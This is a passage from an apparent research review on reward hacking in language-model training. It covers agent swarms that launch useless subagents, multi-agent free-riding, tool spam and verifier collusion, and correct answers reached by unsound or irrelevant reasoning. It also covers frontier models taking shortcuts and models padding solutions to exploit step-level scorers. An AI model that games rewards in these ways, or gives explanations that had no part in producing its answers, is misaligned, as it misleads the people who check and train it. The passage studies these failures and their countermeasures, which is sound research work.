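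### Later models and an outside test

Moonshot has since raised the swarm's maximum from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 and 4,000, according to its April 2026 announcement, *Kimi K2.6*. The model card, also titled *Kimi K2.6*, reports that the new model scored 83.2 per cent on BrowseComp without the swarm and 86.3 per cent with it. The card also lists a WideSearch score of 80.8 per cent without mentioning a swarm. If that is a single-agent result, one K2.6 agent did better on WideSearch than the K2.5 swarm.

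Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (July 2026), the announcement of the next model, reports that K3 scored 91.2 per cent on BrowseComp with a method that compresses the agent's history, and 90.4 per cent with a million-token context window and no compression. It mentions no swarm for either score, which fits the idea that much of the original swarm's gain on this benchmark came from extra room for text. A swarm could still save time. Moonshot offers a swarm version of K3, and its current help page, *Agent Swarm*, still attributes the feature to PARL.

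*SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as orchestrators. It measures the parallelism rate, which is the average number of subagents running at once, and the parallelism gain, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. K2.5 may have started subagents that did little, or it may have divided the work unevenly and then waited for the slowest one.

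Even the gain can make useless work look productive. Suppose the nine idle subagents in the earlier example each spend 12 steps repeating the busy one's work. If the sequential time includes every subagent's work, it rises to 1 + 120 + 1 = 122 steps, but the actual time stays at 14. The gain is then 8.7, compared with 2.3 for the plan that divides the job. Comparing these times with the 12 steps one agent needs would reveal the waste.

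### The same pattern in other team rewards

Zhang's survey identifies five kinds of reward hacking in teams of language models, including spurious parallelism, which Zhang calls pseudo-parallelism. Published work has reported all five, but the survey does not estimate how common they are.

| Failure type | What earns the reward | What the agents do | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | Starting subagents | Start subagents that do no useful work | Reward finished subtasks and count critical steps |
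| Free-riding | The team's result | Leave the work to others | Estimate each agent's contribution |
| Communication padding | Messages that a judge scores well | Write longer messages | Reward resolving a debate, not length |
| Tool spam | Successful tool calls | Make redundant calls | Tie the tool reward to the task's outcome |
| Verifier collusion | Approval by a similar language model | Drift together with the judge | Train the judge against a formal proof checker |

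Free-riding, the behaviour of the lazy agents described earlier, can arise from a shared outcome reward alone. The other four behaviours exploit rewards for something other than the final result, such as the number of subagents or a judge's opinion of a message. Designers often add these rewards because the outcome alone gives too little guidance, so in trying to get agents to follow the intended steps, they can create a new proxy for those steps.

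The countermeasure for tool spam is to reward successful calls only when the whole task succeeds. An agent then gains nothing from redundant calls in a failed attempt, but in a successful attempt they may still receive as much reward as useful ones. Removing the tool reward would end that incentive, but the outcome reward would then not depend on how the agent used its tools, unless extra calls made success less likely or exceeded a limit.

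## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

A model trained on checkable answers usually works alone, and the intended steps are the steps of its reasoning. That reasoning can contain an error that happens to leave the answer correct, or it can have no influence on the answer.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt that reaches the correct answer as a flawed positive if even one of its steps is logically invalid. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, points out that rewarding such an attempt is a mistake only if the designer wanted valid reasoning. In that case the mistake is systematic, so a model can learn to exploit it.

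### Six kinds of flawed positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 other problems. Four doctoral students checked the solutions and sorted the flaws they found into six types.

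| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working, then suddenly the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, as the largest one happens to be | 18 |
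| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Undoing a round means reversing all three operations, but the model counted each reversed operation as a whole round, so it undid only six operations, or two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because any two rounds return a point to where it was, which the model had not noticed. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

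Other flaws are less serious. A model that Mang and colleagues trained differently solved the same problem by proving that two rounds cancel out, then made an arithmetic mistake in an unnecessary final check. That solution also counts as a flawed positive, although its method would work for any number of rounds.

### Answers available without the reasoning

To investigate where the correct expression in a miracle step comes from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and used beam search, a method for finding a model's most probable outputs, to collect 64 candidate answers per problem. The right answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83 per cent for problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent for problems with other flaws.

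Blind guessing cannot explain this. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 per cent of the time. The problems were not simply easy either, since the model solved fewer than 20 per cent of those on the hardest benchmarks in a single attempt, even with reasoning. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers before reinforcement learning, but they describe the evidence as correlational. Finding the correct answer among the top 64 candidates is also weak evidence that the model remembered it. For one problem, the candidates included the correct answer, 809, along with 808, 807, 675 and 1,350, a set that could equally come from a rough estimate.

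An outcome reward gives a correct final answer the same score whether the model recalled it or derived it. But when a solution has gone wrong partway through, the reward encourages a shortcut, because following the faulty working to its end usually earns 0, while jumping to a recalled answer may earn 1.

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the group had chosen problems that the small model, in 32 attempts, had solved only by flawed reasoning. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions hard to judge because they were so brief.

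### Marking against a rubric

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and deduct points for known types of flaw. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and a separate 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce those scores. This smaller model supplied the reward during training.

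The rubric model detected flawed positives with an F1 score of 0.69. An existing process reward model scored 0.38, and a small language model given a list of the flaw types but no rubric scored 0.55. Detection was still far from complete, since 17.6 per cent of the solutions with full marks were flawed.

The main result uses Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, it rose from 26.7 per cent with the outcome reward (about 8 of the 30 problems) to 62.6 per cent with the rubric reward (about 19). The share with at least one correct answer, regardless of reasoning, also rose, from 57.9 to 83.9 per cent. The rubric therefore helped the model solve more problems as well as justify its answers.

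Gemini judged which solutions were sound, and with 1,024 attempts even rare mistakes could matter. It accepted 9 of 304 solutions that human annotators considered flawed, about 3 per cent. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 30 flawed solutions to a problem. But eight of the nine mistakes favoured the model trained on outcomes, so they do not explain the rubric's advantage. Gemini also rejected 93 of 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound.

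The human judgements suggest a smaller change in ordinary attempts. Annotators found flaws in about 38 per cent of the outcome-trained model's correct solutions and 33 per cent of the rubric-trained model's. The rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions, compared with 251 for the outcome-trained model, and nearly the same number of flawed ones.

In a separate count by type, miracle steps fell much further, from 175 to 50. Outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for harmless slips. They left out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have corrected them. The 71 per cent fall in miracle steps therefore covers only flaws that the rubric could detect. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of Gemini's skill at marking.

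*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to questions that combine images and text. It gives the reward model a full reference solution, not just the final answer, so that the model can compare the steps.

### A penalty that depends on progress

Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning are common even before reinforcement learning starts. Ding and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to check correct attempts by three other models and found flaws in 20 to 40 per cent of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct attempts stayed at about 30 per cent. This is consistent with a reward that does not distinguish sound from flawed reasoning, since both kinds of correct attempt became more common in about the same proportion.

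Sound reasoning can become more common even if the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning stays constant. If that share stays at 30 per cent while accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent, correct answers with sound reasoning rise from 14 to 42 per cent of all attempts, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 6 to 18 per cent. This helps to reconcile the finding of a constant share with *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), which counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes did better than the same model before that training for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

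Ding and colleagues first tried treating flawed positives as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at the start than under the ordinary reward but ended with higher accuracy. They argue that a model that cannot yet solve a problem properly can still learn from a flawed attempt that reaches the correct answer, but that rewarding such attempts later in training reinforces unreliable reasoning.

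FAPO, their training method, changes the treatment as the model improves. A sound solution earns 1, a flawed positive earns 1 − λ and a wrong answer earns −1. With the default λ of 1, a flawed positive earns 0. FAPO calculates advantages as GRPO does. If a share α of the attempts at a problem is sound and a share β is wrong, their average reward is α − β, so before rescaling a flawed positive has the advantage

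0 − (α − β) = β − α

Suppose sound attempts earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn −1, and flawed ones, which reach the correct answer by unsound reasoning, earn 0. If one of eight attempts is sound, two are flawed and five are wrong, the flawed attempts have an advantage (their reward minus the group's average) of +0.5, and training makes them more likely. If four are sound, two flawed and two wrong, their advantage is −0.25, and training makes them less likely. Under the ordinary reward, which also gives flawed attempts 1, their advantage would be +1.25 and +0.5 respectively. The switch from reinforcing flawed attempts to discouraging them happens separately for each problem, so training continues to reinforce them on problems that the model rarely solves soundly.

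Stricter penalties worked better in tests with the 7-billion-parameter model. When a flawed positive earned a reward of 1, 1/3, 0 or −1/3, the final scores were 32.1, 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 respectively. (The published results list 1/3 and −1/3 as values of λ, but by the paper's formula they are the rewards.) The method therefore needs some tuning, although Ding and colleagues describe the penalty as parameter-free.

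They trained a 4-billion-parameter detector to find the flaws, using labels from Qwen3-32B. A detector can correctly call a solution flawed without finding the error, so its reward included a penalty that grew with the distance between the step it flagged and the first wrong step. In another experiment, they rewarded the main model for the proportion of steps before its first error. The model learned to leave out uncertain steps, which produced the jumps in reasoning that the group wanted to prevent.

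The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages, and the flawed share is the proportion of correct answers with flawed reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
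| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

Qwen3-32B later measured the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, and the detector may have inherited its blind spots. Human reviewers found a change in the same direction, but they checked only 20 correct answers per model on each test. The penalty made little difference on the multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to succeed.

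The gains in accuracy suggest that sounder reasoning would also have earned more outcome reward, which would mean that ordinary training had stopped in a local optimum. But the gains were on new problems, so sound and flawed methods may have earned the same reward on the training problems, with the sound ones generalizing better.

### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

A chain of reasoning can be free of errors and still make no difference to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the reasoning short. Let the chain have T tokens, and let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading the question and only the first k tokens. The causal importance of reasoning is

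CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is the average of their KL divergences from the distribution halfway between them. If the model gives its answer with probability 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second half, each token in the first half contributes about 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and CIR is about 0.18.

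Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the chain makes sense by itself. After deleting the answer from the chain t to get t′, they ask another language model, the verifier, to follow the reasoning and report where it leads. The verifier does this once with the question q and once without it. If ŷ is the verifier's answer,

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

A vague plan such as "apply the operations in order" scores 0 if the verifier can't work out the answer without the question. A high score is weaker evidence, because the verifier can fill in steps that the chain leaves out.

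Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including matrix manipulation, geometry and word puzzles, using a program that scored only the answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Accuracy could improve without the reasoning becoming more useful, although there was no general collapse. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki eventually wrote "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

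The results varied by task and model. The model with 7 billion parameters ended training with a high SR on more tasks. On the hardest level of MATH, training raised accuracy from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

A low CIR does not always mean that the answer did not depend on the reasoning. If the first tenth of a chain raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest repeats or checks the answer, CIR is only about 0.04, even though the opening steps produced the whole increase. Such chains are common. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a reasoning model's answer is often fixed well before its reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened the chains by up to 55 per cent with little effect on performance.

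### When a task needs no reasoning

Unused reasoning may not be a failure if a model can solve the task without it. To test whether reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the direct-answer models. On the remaining tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This suggests that, on the low-scoring tasks, rewarding accuracy either doesn't favor reasoning over a shortcut or slightly favors the shortcut.

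There is also a mathematical limit on how much reasoning a model can skip. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a transformer, the standard design for language models, has a fixed number of layers. A single pass through them can carry out only a limited number of calculations that depend on one another. Writing a token and reading it back adds another pass. Each task therefore has a ceiling, the best accuracy possible with a fixed number of passes. If filler replaces the content of the reasoning, accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however the model was trained.

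In a test of the theory, small models combined long sequences of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members, a task where the ceiling on accuracy without reasoning is almost the same as random guessing. After reinforcement learning on final answers, the models scored 71 to 80 per cent with their reasoning and 1.4 to 1.9 per cent with it erased, compared with 1.7 per cent for random guessing. On MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the reasoning of larger open-weight models reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Those benchmarks have no known ceiling, and some of the loss could come from the unfamiliar input, but the reasoning clearly contributed to the answers.

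So a model cannot stop reasoning on such a task without lowering its outcome reward. But the theorem does not require the reasoning to be readable or free of errors, and a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning may depend heavily on what the model wrote.

If a task needs no reasoning, unsound reasoning mainly harms people who want to check the work, because they may trust an answer based on an explanation that had no part in producing it. The designer could avoid this by training the model to answer directly, which would also use less compute.

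The objection is less convincing for eight tasks on which Yu and colleagues tried a remedy. After training on outcomes alone, CIR and SR were both near zero, but average accuracy had also levelled off at about 30 per cent, so the model had not mastered the tasks without reasoning. They first fine-tuned the model on worked examples from a stronger model, o3-mini, training it to copy the reasoning but not the separate final answer, and then trained it on outcomes as before. With 512 examples, CIR reached about 0.4, SR about 0.75 and accuracy roughly 60 per cent. CIR and SR also rose when only two examples were used.

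Training therefore seems to have reached a local optimum on these eight tasks. A better way of reasoning would have earned more reward, but training on outcomes did not produce it. The examples may also have taught the model something about the tasks themselves, so the better reasoning style may not account for the whole gain.

The other remedy needs no examples. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward as a bonus. Each bonus generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. This is the expected result if the outcome reward scores more and less useful reasoning equally when both reach the same answer, because the bonus then favors the more useful reasoning. To check that the model had not raised SR by copying the question into its reasoning, they removed paraphrases of the question as well, and the gains remained.

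Like the uplift reward in TraceLift, CIR rewards reasoning that changes what follows. But the model being trained also produces the early answers that CIR uses for comparison, so it could earn the bonus by learning to answer badly when its reasoning is cut short. The outcome reward would not discourage this, because it scores only answers given after the full chain of reasoning.

### Shortcuts in newer models

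Most of these experiments used small models. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested eleven larger ones on difficult science and mathematics problems. They looked for correct answers in which a shortcut, such as a guess or a numerical search, replaced an essential step in the derivation. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2 per cent of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11.0 per cent from Kimi K3, 21.0 per cent from GPT-5.5 and 23.7 per cent from Claude Opus 4.8. The highest rate, 44.1 per cent, came from GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison.

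Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, appearing in 2.2 per cent of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3 per cent at olympiad level and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Newer GPT and Gemini versions took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors. Claude Opus improved in the same way up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts and was less accurate.

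Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because their detector, a vote among language models, missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that human experts had identified. But it also flagged 17 per cent of the solutions that the experts considered clean. At these error rates, it would underestimate the shortcut rate only if the true rate were above about 30 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, it would report about 21 per cent. The detector flagged few solutions to easy problems, so its error rates probably vary with difficulty.

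Some of the shortcuts are also valid proofs. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model estimated the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer. The solution does not, however, show the skill the problem was meant to test.

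In a further experiment, three of the models were told not to use shortcuts and were allowed to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent, and accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent. The models declined 22.5 per cent of the problems. Correct answers without shortcuts also fell, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent of all attempts.

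The models seem to have been unable to derive sound solutions to many of these problems. On such problems, an outcome reward would favour shortcuts, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and a failed derivation never does. Ren and colleagues did not train the models, so their results do not show that outcome rewards caused the behaviour. On easier contest mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of correct answers without shortcuts from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, which suggests that the models had sometimes taken shortcuts when they could have completed a derivation.

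## Rewarding the intermediate steps

When an agent could take the intended steps but does not, the designer can try rewarding the steps directly. This bonus cannot make the agent prefer the intended route unless it changes the ranking of policies, and if it does, the agent may find a way to collect the bonus without doing what the designer wanted.

### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe to add in any task. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the task reward, the bonus

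F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a positive bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})]

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one, so only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Designers set the potential of every final state to zero, which reduces the total to −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started.

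Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer gives high potentials to the states along the intended route:

| Route | Potentials | Bonuses | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1, 3, 6, 0 | 1.7, 2.4, −6 | 1.7 + 2.16 − 4.86 = −1 |
| Shortcut | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.1, −0.1, −1 | −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.81 = −1 |

The agent on the intended route collects positive bonuses for two steps and loses them all on the third. Potential-based shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, without changing their ranking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains the theorem's converse, that no other form of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment, though other forms can preserve them in particular ones.

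Two routes that earn the same outcome reward still earn the same return after shaping, and a shortcut that was ahead stays ahead by the same margin. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only reaching the goal earns a reward, all finite attempts that miss it also still have the same return after shaping. Its method does not require the potential to be zero at final states, which speeds up learning at the risk of changing the best policy. A designer could do the same to favour the intended route, provided the final state records which route the agent took. But this amounts to adding the value of the steps, g(z), to the reward.

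Shaping can still help an agent out of a local optimum because it provides feedback before the agent reaches the goal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learning agent with the bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with each value estimate raised by Φ(s). Under the usual rules for choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are valuable, and experience can later correct it. A good guess may lead the agent to the intended route first, but if a shortcut earns as much, the reward does not favor staying on that route.

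### Driving in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned a reward on the part of each circle where it drove towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

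An example adapted from Klassen's lecture slides shows how the potential prevents this. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back then gives 1, so an agent that repeats this often enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus also subtracts 3 for the step back, which then gives −4. The round trip now gives −2, the same as without any bonus.

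Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus in small grid worlds. The agent saw only nearby squares and had to find the single gap in a line of wall or lava. One bonus rewarded every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored every increase, so the agent could collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares. This cycle takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it indefinitely earns up to about 2.0 after discounting. A direct trip to the goal earns less than 2 from the task and the bonus together. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. When the same distance served as a potential, agents ended with success rates of 97 per cent on the wall task and 61 per cent on the lava task.

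But the theorem concerns only the best policy, and training can still go wrong on the way to it. The results on the lava task, averaged over ten runs in which the agent saw a 7-by-7 area, were:

| Potential | Final success (%) | Early attempts ending in lava (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 22.5 |
| Straight-line distance | 61 | 53.3 |
| Shortest path around obstacles | 93 | 28.9 |

The drop from 76 to 61 per cent could be due to chance, but the extra deaths follow from the formula. The potential is zero in final states, which include lava because falling in ends the attempt, and negative everywhere else. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal earns a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava but only about 0.12 for the best step forward. The total bonus over a whole attempt is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward separates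 the two outcomes, and an agent still acting almost at random has not yet learned this.

Even the better potential sometimes failed. On the wall task, when the agent saw only a 5-by-5 area, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while every run without a bonus learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small reward that the formula gives for each step far from the goal. They turned this reward into a penalty by adding a constant to the potential, but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

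### Subgoals that pay once

To make an agent prefer the intended route, a designer needs a bonus that changes how the routes rank. Rewarding each subgoal only once prevents the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly by going in circles. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, studied subgoals that an agent can reach at most once per attempt, such as picking up a key.

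The paper measures computation by the number of sweeps of value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. With a reward only at the goal, information about it spreads one step per sweep, so an agent that starts eight steps away needs eight sweeps. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, rewarding those subgoals reduces the number of sweeps to the number of steps in the longest gap between them, which is three in one of the paper's examples. The agent still finds the shortest path.

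If different routes pass through different subgoals, the agent may take a detour. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is worth 10. One route reaches it in five steps, and another takes eight steps but passes a subgoal worth 5 on the fourth:

direct route: 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6

route with subgoal: 5 × 0.9³ + 10 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 8.4

The bonus has made the agent slower to reach the goal, which defeats its purpose if the designer wanted the subgoal only to speed the agent up. But it has also created a preference for the subgoal, which potential-based shaping cannot do, and this is useful if the designer wanted the subgoal for its own sake.

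A test by Zhai and colleagues on a small version of Pac-Man shows the difference between bonuses an agent can collect once and those it can collect repeatedly. Winning was worth 10 and losing −10. After 1,000 training attempts, the agent won 0.6 per cent of games without a bonus and 78.0 per cent with a bonus of 1 for each food pellet. When a bonus of 1 for every step it survived was added to the pellet bonus, it won 2.5 per cent, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost. After 2,500 attempts, the agent with no bonus had caught up and won 96.0 per cent of games, but the one with the survival bonus won only 12.9 per cent.

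A bonus given only once still depends on measuring the subgoal correctly, as in the flipped brick example. Phasing out a bonus, as Moonshot did with its orchestrator's bonuses, also ends the preference the bonus created.

### Judging the steps of a solution

Written reasoning seldom has a fixed list of subgoals, so somebody has to judge each step, which is called process supervision. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome supervision on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. The process-based methods used human-written worked solutions, or annotations marking the first major mistake in the model's own solutions.

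The group measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a correct answer contained at least one wrong step. In each case, they picked one of 96 solutions, either by majority vote or with a reward model. In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed reasoning among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
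| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| RL on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then RL on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then RL on a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The methods in the first two rows produced about the same number of wrong answers, but flawed reasoning was much more common after training on final answers. Training the imitating model further on final answers reduced its wrong answers but did not improve its reasoning. Both results are to be expected if the reward does not depend on the steps. The reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent is the average of 7.9 per cent, which counts only flaws that both raters found, and 31.7 per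 cent, which counts flaws that either found.

With reward models, outcome and process supervision gave nearly the same results on both measures.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* found a clear advantage for process supervision in 2023. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems from MATH. A process reward model trained on these labels then chose among many solutions to each new problem, scoring each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. The chosen answers were wrong on 21.8 per cent of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, 27.1 per cent were wrong, compared with 36.2 per cent for an outcome reward model and 38.7 per cent for a majority vote. These figures measure only final answers, so they do not show how often a correct answer came from flawed reasoning.

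The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first, the outcome reward model could already judge steps in short arithmetic problems, so step labels had little to add. In a longer competition solution, a step label shows where the mistake is, while a wrong answer shows only that there is one. Uesato and colleagues also had far fewer step labels, 9,856, or about one eightieth as many as *Let's Verify Step by Step*. With so few, they started their process reward model from the trained outcome reward model, which probably made the two models more alike. *Let's Verify Step by Step* also used a more capable language model.

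The exam comparison has its own weakness, because its two reward models learned from different sets of solutions. A smaller experiment removed this difference by having a large process reward model, instead of annotators, label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. Neither study shows how much of their disagreement comes from harder problems, more labels or a stronger model.

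More recent work supports the idea that outcome supervision can teach a model to check steps under the right conditions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier that writes out its reasoning before predicting whether a solution's answer is correct. The reward covers only that prediction, but the verifier also gets better at judging steps. The argument depends on the validity of the steps determining the outcome, so it does not apply to flawed positives, in which invalid steps lead to a correct answer.

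### Padding and the lowest score

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used its reward model only to choose among finished solutions. Training a language model on step scores is riskier because the model can exploit the scorer's errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

Some of the danger comes from how the scores are combined. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in an attempt, so if every step has a positive score, more steps mean more reward. A model can exploit this by padding a solution with easy steps, such as restating the question or checking that 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose a sound solution has three steps, and a padded version adds five easy ones that score 0.95 each:

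| Solution | Scores of main steps | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.60 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Sound, padded | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 7.35 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Wrong second step, padded | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 6.65 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

The sum is more than twice as high for the padded wrong solution as for the short, sound one. The product penalises the wrong step but also falls with each harmless extra step. The padding doesn't change the minimum, which is low whenever any step scores badly.

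*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes PURE, a method that uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. It transforms the step scores so that their sum is close to the lowest original score, which lets an ordinary training algorithm use them. Training with plain sums collapsed at training step 25, even when the reward also included checks of final answers. PURE remained stable for more than 200 training steps, and the model reached an average benchmark score of 49.3. Adding answer checks for 800 of the 8,000 training problems raised this to 53.3.

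Using the minimum step score as the reward delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, the step-based reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. This happened in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone, and including some known answers reduced the problem. Using the minimum can also favour solutions with too few steps, because each extra step is another chance of a low score. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to one sound step in ten, 27 per cent of sound three-step solutions will contain a low score, compared with 65 per cent of sound ten-step solutions. A model could then increase its reward by leaving out steps, as Ding and colleagues' model did when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error.

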